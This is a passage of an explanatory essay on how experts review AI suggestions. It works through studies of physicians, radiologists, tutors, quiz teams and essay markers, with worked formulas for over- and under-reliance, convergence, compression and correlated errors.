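Rare diseases create this problem even for experienced doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians with rare blood disorders but did not improve specialists' performance. Biased model output greatly reduced the benefit, and having the models reason further did not fix this. The specialists presumably already knew most of what a good list would contain, whereas the less experienced physicians depended on the list's quality.

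*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a 2026 study of 42 orthopaedic physicians, found no significant difference between intermediate and senior physicians in how much they gained from a model's help. The researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The study also left out junior physicians, who might have differed most.

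*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI suggestion when it is harder to verify. Qualified reviewers may therefore miss an error because they can't check the suggestion, but they also miss errors they could have checked. A specialist who has never seen a certain disease may need access to a reference book or a colleague to check the suggestion. The Greek teachers could check theirs by counting right answers, so more knowledge of the subject would hardly have helped them. An organisation can find out which problem it has by having its experts answer the same cases unaided.

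### Knowing the field and knowing about AI

Knowing how AI works can't replace knowing the field. A doctor may understand that language models invent plausible details and still not know which detail in a diagnosis is false. She needs the patient's case and her knowledge of medicine to find it.

General knowledge of AI may even make people overconfident. In a study Requarth describes, participants used ChatGPT to answer questions from an American law school entrance test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. Similarly, the teachers who rated themselves good with technology seemed to defer more to harsh AI marks than their colleagues did, although the difference was uncertain. Neither study randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. Among the radiologists, previous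 experience with AI tools made no reliable difference to how much they gained from AI help.

Information about the particular case seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

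The researchers produced the ratings by averaging scores from three other language models. The physicians may have checked doubtful recommendations more carefully, or they may have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. In the second case, the ratings would help only when the other models detected the error. If they all made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would give the physician one more reason to accept it.

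## When experts reject correct suggestions

A reviewer who rejects every suggestion catches every error, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove skill. If the AI system is usually right, rejecting its correct suggestions can do more harm than catching its errors prevents.

### Scoring both mistakes together

Suppose a sceptical expert and a deferring novice review the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI system is wrong on 10 of them.

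| | Sceptical expert | Deferring novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 90 | 12 | 2 |
| Final right answers, out of 100 | 85 | 89 |

The expert catches seven of the system's errors and the novice catches one, yet the expert finishes four answers behind. She overrode the system 19 times and was right on only 7 of those occasions. A single formula covers both kinds of mistake:

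final error rate = q × o + (1 − q) × u

Here q is the system's error rate, o is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts, and u is the share of right suggestions she rejects. This gives 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.133, or 15%, for the expert and 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.022, or 11%, for the novice. Because the system is right nine times as often as it is wrong, a one-point rise in u adds nine times as many errors as a one-point rise in o. If both reviewers kept the same values of o and u, the expert would make fewer errors than the novice once the system was wrong on more than about 16% of cases.

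### Tutors and untrained volunteers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar pattern among 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After a short lesson, both groups judged whether tutors' messages to students were examples of effective praise, which credits effort instead of ability. Each person judged 20 messages without AI and 80 with answers from GPT-4, a language model. The researchers chose the messages so that the AI was wrong on 4 in every 20.

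Across all 100 judgements, the novices were right 74.7% of the time and the tutors 71.2%. Those averages include the round without AI, so the table shows that round separately from the average of the four rounds with AI.

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
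| Wrong answers where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

The novices accepted more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the tutors did, but they also accepted more of its correct ones, which were four times as common. At these acceptance rates, the tutors would have scored higher than the novices only if the AI had been wrong on more than about 42% of messages. Neither group matched the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

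The tutors were experts by training, but they judged the messages no better than the novices when both worked alone, so they had little extra knowledge to justify their scepticism. Their average age was 22, so the result may not apply to teachers with decades of practice. The novices also may not have gained more from the AI than the tutors did, since the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant.

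Written explanations led both groups to reject fewer correct AI verdicts but accept more wrong ones, and did not significantly change overall accuracy. An organisation that adds explanations to make experts less sceptical may therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better reader

Experts can also waste good advice without rejecting it, by adjusting their judgements too little or in the wrong direction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Yu and colleagues used the same experiment to analyse which radiologists gain from AI.

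The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The researchers showed them the image alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, gave a probability for each condition from the image alone. The radiologists then gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

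Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with five experienced chest specialists. The specialists saw the image and the patient's history, and a condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%.

By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdicts, and reading took 4% longer. Showing them the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

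Radiologists' average performance didn't change because gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. They improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped them on cases where they had been unsure, and made them worse where they had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

### Two errors in combining the evidence

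More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark, the probability that someone would reach by combining her own reading and the AI's prediction correctly. They worked in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 33% is odds of 0.5. Their model is:

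log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A Bayesian gives both terms full weight, so b and d are 1. Because she and the AI have looked at the same image, she also takes into account what she has already seen when calculating the factor.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight (the estimate of b was 0.26, against 0.88 for d). They also wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading.

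A made-up case shows how the errors combine. One patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist reads a patient's X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of the condition, and then the AI estimates 40%. In past cases with this pair of estimates, a third of patients had the condition. The right answer is therefore 33%, so the AI's estimate should halve her odds from 1 to 0.5. It is mild evidence against the condition because the AI's estimate is usually higher for patients who look this suspicious to her and have the condition.

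If she forgets that the AI's prediction draws on the same shadow she saw, she compares the predicted 40% with the 10% rate of the condition among all patients. The odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%, so she takes the prediction as strong evidence for the condition.

| How she combines the two | Calculation | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 × 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives the AI too little weight | 1 × 0.5^0.26 | 46% |
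| Treats the AI as independent | 1 × 6 | 86% |
| Makes both errors | 1 × 6^0.26 | 61% |

If she gives the AI too little weight, her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she still does better than she would without it. Treating the AI as independent moves her estimate in the wrong direction. When she makes both errors, the low weight makes that shift smaller, but her estimate still rises from 50% to 61% when it should have fallen.

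The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas the benchmark estimates fell. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction increased the average error by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. In another 25.1%, it would move the estimate in the right direction and not too far, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, it would move the estimate in the right direction but too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, the three effects almost cancel out.

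Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and they had to estimate the correct factors from the experiment's own data. But the finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate doesn't depend on the statistical model.

### Giving the case to one or the other

If experts are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own judgement, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction should decide it. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. Based on the radiologists' own recommendations, they treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition.

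For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best when they could not see its prediction. Withholding an uncertain prediction has much the same effect as using an AI system that declines to answer.

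The conclusion is that cases should mostly go to either the human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human assisted by AI. This applies only as long as radiologists keep making errors in combining the AI's prediction with their own evidence. In the same calculation, a radiologist who combined the two correctly would see the AI's prediction in most cases where missing a condition would be very harmful.

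The calculation also covers only one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, even if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was uncertain about. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the advice holds for generative AI, such as chatbots. A hospital would also need legal permission to let software decide cases alone, and no one would check for the AI's confident mistakes.

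### The same signal with an AI label

Radiologists might underweight any second opinion, whether or not it comes from a machine. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) isolated the effect of the source with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who came from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians read descriptions of invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided on treatment, before and after seeing one more piece of evidence. For some physicians, this was the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test they use routinely, and for others it was an AI tool's prediction. The researchers told them how accurate the source was, and the accuracy was the same for both.

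Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than in response to a dipstick. About a third largely ignored the AI. If that third had not changed their estimates at all and the others had responded to the AI as much as to a dipstick, the average response would have been 33% lower, so the physicians who largely ignored the AI may account for most of the gap.

These sceptics' clinics used less technology, but official records showed no other clear difference from other doctors in how they practised, what they prescribed or the quality of their care. The sceptics were more likely to doubt the tool in general and to object that they couldn't see how it worked.

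The physicians who did use the AI responded about correctly to its positive results but too weakly to its negative ones. The AI, like a dipstick, was better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. According to published figures, a positive dipstick result roughly doubles the odds of infection, while a negative one divides them by three. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

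The physicians also made the radiologists' second error. When they saw both the dipstick result and an AI prediction that already took it into account, they responded almost as strongly as if the two had been separate pieces of evidence, even though the researchers had told them about the overlap.

This discussion paper has not been peer-reviewed, and both the tool and the patients were hypothetical. The physicians had used dipsticks for years and had never seen this tool. Part of the 41% may therefore reflect caution about anything new, or reasonable doubt that a new product is as accurate as described. Some of that caution might fade with use.

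### Quiz players who used AI well

Experts sometimes make use of good suggestions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave its final answer.

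The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers were right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than if they had always picked the better of the two AI suggestions. The question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. Players could probably also recognise many right answers when they saw them, which a radiologist looking at a faint shadow often can't do.

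Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance on AI was more common than over-reliance. Teams that were wrong at first did not adopt an AI teammate's right answer in 3.9% of 998 cases, while teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of 666. These figures are approximate, because the two groups can't overlap but add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the paper lists.

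The comparison also depends on which cases are in the denominator. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI teammate agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to drop it. In the other 62, teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time. Overall, teams still got more answers wrong by missing help than by giving up right answers, about 39 compared with 11.

In 31 cases, one AI teammate repeated the team's mistake and the other was right. Teams missed the right answer in 20 of these cases, which accounted for about half of all missed answers. Teams were also more likely to miss help when they were confident in a wrong answer (16.9%) than when they were unsure (1.1%).

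Gor and colleagues report that stronger players were better calibrated, with a gap between confidence and accuracy of 8%, compared with 22% for weaker players. But they also report that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI, and that strong teams were especially prone to trust an AI teammate that confirmed their mistake. Nine teams are too few to settle whether stronger players use AI better.

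In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer on their own unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on throughout. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points the AI would have won.

### When scepticism is worth its cost

Scepticism does more harm as the system's errors become rarer. A sceptical habit that helped with an early version of a system can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, unless reviewers learn how much the system has improved.

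The harm done by each mistake matters too, and it can reverse the ranking of the sceptical expert and the deferring novice. In their 100 cases, the expert accepted 6 fewer wrong suggestions than the novice and rejected 10 more right ones. She therefore does less harm if accepting a wrong suggestion is at least 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might be so if the system's errors are missed tumours and hers are unnecessary follow-up scans. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed tumour as 2, her mistakes add up to 18 units and the novice's to 20. But if the system's errors are the false alarms and she rejects correct warnings of a tumour, her total is 27 and the novice's is 13. An organisation can't assume that the sceptical reviewer is safer without knowing which errors the system and the reviewer each tend to make.

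Scepticism is easiest to justify when the expert has information that the AI lacks. The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, and CheXpert did not have access to it. A radiologist who overrides the AI because the notes mention a persistent cough is adding evidence. If she overrides it after reading only the same image, she is mostly trusting her own reading over that of a system that outperforms most of her colleagues. The Danish physicians could question and examine the patient, but a real tool of this kind would draw on records from far more patients than any doctor sees, so those who ignored it would have lost information they couldn't replace.

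Doctors seem to hold on to their own view more in areas they know well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians planned treatment for 200 written cases and could revise each plan after seeing an AI recommendation. They left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but in only 7.5% of specialist ones. Overall, the share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. It is sensible for doctors to trust their own judgement more in familiar cases, but these figures don't show whether the plans they kept were worth keeping.

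With fairly little effort, an organisation can check its sceptical reviewers by recording every override and finding out later who was right. On yes-or-no questions where both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a reviewer whose overrides are right less than half the time would do better to accept every suggestion. The expert in the example was right in 7 of 19 overrides, well below half. If she notes her reason each time, she may also find that she is usually right when she cites something the AI couldn't see and usually wrong when she simply disagrees.

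## How to calculate the pull of a shared suggestion toward the middle

A record of overrides shows which suggestions a reviewer rejected. It doesn't show whether several reviewers who saw the same suggestion each moved partway toward it. A simple model is enough to estimate how that movement changes their answers:

final answer = (1 − w) × own answer + w × suggestion

Here w is the weight of advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The examples below use 0.5, which is close to the values reported for pathologists and GPs.

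A shared suggestion can make different experts' answers to the same case more alike (convergence). It can also move answers to different cases toward the middle of the scale (compression), so strong and weak cases both look more ordinary.

### Convergence on one case

Three experts would mark an essay 78, 72 and 66 on their own. The AI system suggests 64, and each expert moves halfway to it, so the final marks are 71, 68 and 65. The range halves from 12 marks to 6, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls to a quarter, from 24 to 6. The mean drops from 72 to 68. If every expert moves the same fraction w of the way to the suggestion, the range is multiplied by 1 − w and the variance by (1 − w)².

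The shared suggestion makes the experts agree more whether or not the AI is right. If the essay deserves 64, the error in their mean falls from 8 marks to 4. If it deserves 72, the error rises from 0 to 4. The final marks are the same in both cases, so close agreement between them isn't evidence that they are accurate.

Agreement is more informative when people judge separately. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI decisions, explains that majority voting works if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. A shared suggestion can make their errors highly correlated. Suppose a university sends an essay to another marker whenever two experts' marks differ by 10 or more. Marks of 78 and 66 would trigger the check, but if both experts saw an AI's suggested mark of 64 and moved to 71 and 65, their marks would not.

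Convergence also depends on which experts move toward the suggestion. If the expert who gave 78 ignores the AI's suggestion of 64, the one who gave 72 moves halfway to it and the one who gave 66 adopts it, the final marks are 78, 68 and 64. The average weight on the suggestion is still 0.5, but the range has grown from 12 to 14.

### Compression across cases

Now suppose that the AI system marks too cautiously, so that its marks are only 0.4 times as far from the average of 60 as they should be. It gives 68 to an essay worth 80 and 52 to one worth 40. An expert who would have marked both correctly alone, but who moves halfway toward the AI system's marks, gives them 74 and 46. The gap between the essays shrinks from 40 marks to 28.

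If c is the share of the distance left in the AI's suggestion, the share left in the expert's final mark is 1 − w(1 − c). In this example, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The table compares this AI with one that marks both essays correctly. In each case, three experts move halfway to the suggestion.

| Essay | Experts alone | With a correct AI | With a compressing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 80 | 86, 80, 74 | 83, 80, 77 | 77, 74, 71 |
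| Worth 40 | 46, 40, 34 | 43, 40, 37 | 49, 46, 43 |

The experts converge equally with either AI, but only the second compresses their marks. Someone who checked only the markers' agreement on each essay would therefore miss the compression.

Compression matters most where a fixed threshold decides the outcome. British universities usually award first-class marks from 70 upwards. If compression shrinks each mark's distance from 60 to 0.7 of its original size, an essay needs an unaided mark of about 74.3 to receive a 70. Essays that the expert would have marked between 70 and 74 unaided therefore miss a first.

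But if the essays compete for a fixed number of prizes, this kind of compression would not by itself change the winners, because it leaves the order of the essays unchanged. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a related point about hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without a job whether employers all use one algorithm or use different ones, though they may not be the same applicants.

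### The Cambridge essay study

There is good evidence that AI systems give middling marks. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, compared the official marks for 761 psychology essays with those given by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. A team led by the University of Cambridge collected the essays from 125 students at three British universities.

The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays, then used each model's best prompt on all of them. Some prompts described the expected spread of marks or warned the model against compressing it. Even with the best prompts, every model's marks were on average several points too low for essays that humans had marked 75, and several points too high for those marked 50. AI and human marks agreed on average for essays that humans had marked in the upper 50s to low 60s.

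OpRaise also calculated a compression score, which compares the spread of the AI's marks with the spread of the human marks. A score of 1 means the spreads are equal. The scores ranged from 0.47, for Gemini on the Cambridge essays, to 0.82, for Claude on the Nottingham essays.

Part of this pattern would also appear with a second human marker. Some essays marked 75 got that mark because the marker was generous, and another marker would tend to give them less. Chance errors like this also widen the spread of human marks. If two human markers' marks had a correlation of 0.65, for example, the spread of the essays' true quality would be about 0.8 of the spread of one marker's marks, so even a perfect marker would have a compression score of about 0.8. The score of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of compression, but 0.47 is hard to explain by chance errors.

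However, a model's marks can also vary for reasons other than quality. All three models gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with more complex sentences, though these features barely predicted the human marks. The compression score may therefore overstate c, the share of real differences in quality that survives in the AI's marks.

The models awarded the same degree class as the human markers for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect the range of marks explains the difference, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A system that gives middling marks looks accurate when most essays are middling. An organisation that tests an AI system on ordinary cases could easily overestimate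 how well it handles exceptional ones.

The study shows that a model's suggested marks may be compressed, but it can't show how far a human marker would follow them, because it measured models, not people who had seen a model's marks. OpRaise lists inappropriate deference by markers as a risk that needs further research.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found compression outside university essays, when models rate summaries and dialogue, and argues that in clinical ratings it would be a matter of patient safety. Compression can be reduced, however. *MADRAG* (2026) tested a marking system that retrieves reference material and has several models debate the score. Where at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score, this system was wrong by about 1 point on average, compared with more than 1.5 for simpler systems, and retrieval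 helped more than debate.

### When averaging helps and when it hurts

Moving toward a suggestion can make each expert more accurate and still make a panel of experts less accurate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, explains that panels work because the random errors in independent opinions tend to offset one another, which brings the average closer to the truth. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the experts take from the same suggestion.

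Suppose that each expert's errors have a variance of 100, which means that a typical error is about 10 marks. The AI's errors have the same variance, nobody marks too high or too low on average, and all the errors are independent. If n experts each give the suggestion weight w, the error variance of their mean is:

(1 − w)² × 100 / n + w² × 100

Adding experts reduces the first part, which comes from their own errors. It does nothing to the second, which comes from the AI. With w at 0.5, the results are:

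| Number of experts | Error variance of the mean without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 27.8 |

The suggestion makes a single expert much more accurate but does not improve the mean of three experts. With nine experts, it raises the error variance of the mean from 11.1 to 27.8, and adding more aided experts cannot bring it below 25. At this weight, the mean of nine would improve only if the AI's own error variance were below 33, a third of an expert's.

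The AI's opinion would help the panel if the organiser counted it once, as a tenth independent mark, because the variance would fall to 10. It does harm when all nine experts give it half the weight in their own marks. A weight of 0.5 makes each expert's own mark as accurate as possible, but the panel would do best if each member used only 0.1, so experts who each behave sensibly can produce a worse collective result.

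*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a similar result for organisations that screen job applicants or borrowers. Their decisions can get worse overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one of them. *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) also found, in simulations based on experimental data, that groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

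Hedden and Raghavan accept that pooling varied judgements has advantages, but they don't think this rules out a shared system. A single system that contains many different algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better. They are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

Compression adds an error that averaging the experts' marks cannot remove. If the AI suggests 68 on average for an essay worth 80, the mean of the aided experts will be about 74, however many there are. That error of 6 marks adds 36 to the average squared error. For one aided expert, the total is 86, slightly lower than the 100 she would have alone. For the mean of nine experts, the total is 63.8 with the AI and 11.1 without it.

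### When errors are already shared

The nine-expert example exaggerates the harm if the experts were never independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Half of each aided expert's error variance comes from the AI, so r is 0.5 and the nine aided experts are equivalent to 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent aided experts.

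Kohli applied the formula to nine language models, from seven families, that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The experiment shows that agreement can be much weaker evidence when errors are correlated, but it doesn't measure how correlated strongly aided experts' errors are, because all the judges were AI systems.

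People share some errors even without AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. If the nine experts' errors had a correlation of 0.2, using AI would raise the error variance of their mean from 28.9 to 32.2, a far smaller increase than in the original example. But if the AI's errors also had a correlation of 0.2 with the experts' errors, the variance with AI would be 42.2. Such a correlation is plausible because models learn from what people have written.

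Giving the experts different models may not restore much independence. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation came from surprising outcomes, which any forecaster would have misjudged. If the models' marking errors were equally correlated, and three of the nine experts used each model, the variance would fall only from 27.8 to 23.9. If the models' errors were independent, it would fall to 11.1, the same as without AI.

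Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. He examined forecasts on the website Metaculus for 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for the forecasts' movement toward the actual outcome, he found no detectable pull toward the AI's answers. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The human forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models.

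People can learn shared errors before they start work. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. AI help during training made individuals more accurate, but it led to more shared errors than AI help during the diagnostic task. In the second experiment, however, novices who had AI help with earlier cases made fewer shared errors when they later worked alone, so using the same AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike.

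### Why people accept the default

The examples so far assume a value for w. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) offers an explanation of where w comes from. In its model, people use generative AI to produce work they could also do themselves, such as a news article. Each person's preferred version is a point on a line, which for a journalist might be her political orientation. The population's preferences form a bell curve, which is available to the AI.

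If a user tells the AI nothing about her preference, she gets the default output, which is the population's average. She can get something closer to what she wants by describing it, but this takes effort. The AI combines her description with the average:

output = (1 − w) × her description + w × population average

The more precise her description, the lower w is. She chooses it to minimise her total cost:

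w(1 − w)σ² + w²d² − (λ/2) × ln w

Here σ is the standard deviation of preferences in the population, d is the distance between her preference and the average, and λ is the penalty per unit of effort. The terms are, in order, the random error from an imprecise description, the error from the pull toward the average, and the penalty for the effort of describing what she wants. Describing it perfectly would take infinite effort. She can also work without AI, for a fixed penalty.

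The table shows the model's results when σ and λ are 1 and the cost of working alone is 1.2. Distances are in standard deviations.

| Distance from average (d) | What she does | Average distance of output | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Describes her preference roughly | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Describes it in more detail | 1.57 | 1.12 |
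| 3 | Works alone | 3 | 1.20 |

With these values, about 61% of the population accepts the default, because they are within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average. Output changes most for people just inside that limit, whose mild preferences are close enough to the default that correcting it isn't worth the effort.

If everyone uses the AI, their outputs vary less than their preferences do, and they vary even less when it takes more effort to tell the AI what they want. Nobody in the model is biased or careless, so training people to resist anchoring would not remove this narrowing. Making it easier for them to tell the AI what they want would reduce it.

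The model assumes that:

- every output is good enough to use, so people differ only in taste;
- preferences lie on a single line, and the AI knows how common each one is;
- users know how the AI will respond and weigh the costs rationally;
- effort, and working alone, cost the same for everyone;
- users decide whether to use the AI before they see its output.

Castro and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. Outputs still narrowed when preferences had a flat or two-peaked distribution, and when users could reject the output after seeing it. The assumption about taste is harder to apply to a reviewer's work. A journalist's preferred slant is right for her by definition, but an expert's mark can be wrong, so moving it toward the average may improve it.

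### Training on the narrowed output

Castro and colleagues also simulated what happens when each new AI learns from the outputs of the previous round. The AI learns a narrower range of preferences than people really have, so users must work harder to get anything unusual. More of them accept the default, which further narrows the next round of training data. If everyone always uses the AI, variety can shrink each round, and once it has disappeared it never returns. Outputs may also gather around a few popular versions, because the AI wrongly treats a detailed description as confirmation that the user wants the nearest of them.

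Variety can't disappear for good if people can work alone. When the AI's output becomes too uniform, people with the most unusual preferences stop using it. Their work brings variety back into the training data, the AI improves, people return to it, and the cycle can begin again. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) describes AI-generated content as becoming more uniform when these users leave. That is true of the AI's output at the time, but the work they do alone keeps the total range of what people produce wider.

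The simulated AI learns only from the latest round of outputs. Developers can also train on older or newly collected human work, which should slow the narrowing.

### What the model implies for unusual views

People with unusual views lose the most in the model. In the table, the combined loss from effort and reduced accuracy is 0.25 for the user half a standard deviation from the average and 1.12 for the user two standard deviations away. The second user's article still ends up closer to the average than she wanted.

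Narrowing the AI's assumed range of views makes this worse. People near the average gain little, because the default already suits them, while those further out must put in more effort or stop using the AI. When everyone uses the AI and effort is burdensome, the population as a whole does better if the assumed range is wider than the real one.

A small bias to one side is harder to notice because it helps people on that side about as much as it hurts those on the other, so the total loss hardly changes. Still, everyone who accepts the default adopts the bias, while users who correct the output remove part of it. The full bias carries over into what people produce only if correcting the output takes too much effort for anyone to do it and nobody can work without the AI.

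An expert may face a similar choice when she would give an essay 80 and the AI suggests 68. She can accept a mark near 68 without effort, but she may have to justify an 80 in writing. She may have seen a strength that the AI missed, or she may have misjudged the essay. The model counts any move away from her own view as a loss, so it can't distinguish these cases.

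## Checking whether experts' answers have become more alike

The formulas for convergence and compression predict how much a shared suggestion should narrow the spread of experts' answers, given how strongly each expert follows it. An organisation has to compare experts' answers with and without the suggestion on the same cases to find out whether this has happened in a real review.

### What to compare

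Researchers can divide the experts at random into two groups, showing one group suggestions on the odd-numbered cases and the other on the even-numbered ones. Every case then has answers from experts who saw the suggestion and from experts who didn't, and every expert answers some cases with suggestions and some without. At least two experts must answer each case in each condition so that their agreement within that condition can be measured.

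The organisation can then make four comparisons between the aided and unaided answers.

| Comparison | How to calculate it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among experts | Standard deviation of their marks for the same case, averaged over cases. For categories, the share of pairs who chose the same one | Whether they agree on the right answer |
| Distance to the AI's answer | Average gap between each expert's answer and the AI's | Whether moving closer was an improvement |
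| Quality | Error against an independent right answer, or a practical outcome such as sales | Whether the experts still add anything to the AI |
| Cases only the human gets right | Number of cases where the expert is right and the AI is wrong | Whether gains on other cases outweigh a loss here |

To check for convergence, the organisation has to measure the spread between experts' marks on the same case. The spread of all the marks together also depends on how much the cases differ, so it mixes convergence with compression. To check for compression, the organisation should see whether the average aided mark for each case is closer to the middle of the scale than the average unaided mark.

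The unaided group is the baseline needed for judging how close experts' answers are to the AI's, because good experts will often agree with a good system they have never seen.

Agreement also rises when people become more accurate. Two experts who are each right on 70% of yes-or-no cases, with unrelated errors, will agree on 58% of them. If both improve to 90%, they will agree on 82%. Shared mistakes are better evidence that answers have become more alike for reasons other than accuracy. Two experts who are each wrong on 20% of cases should both be wrong on only 4% if their errors are unrelated. If they are both wrong on 8%, their errors are related, but perhaps only because some cases are hard for everyone. The organisation should therefore check whether unaided experts also share more errors than expected.

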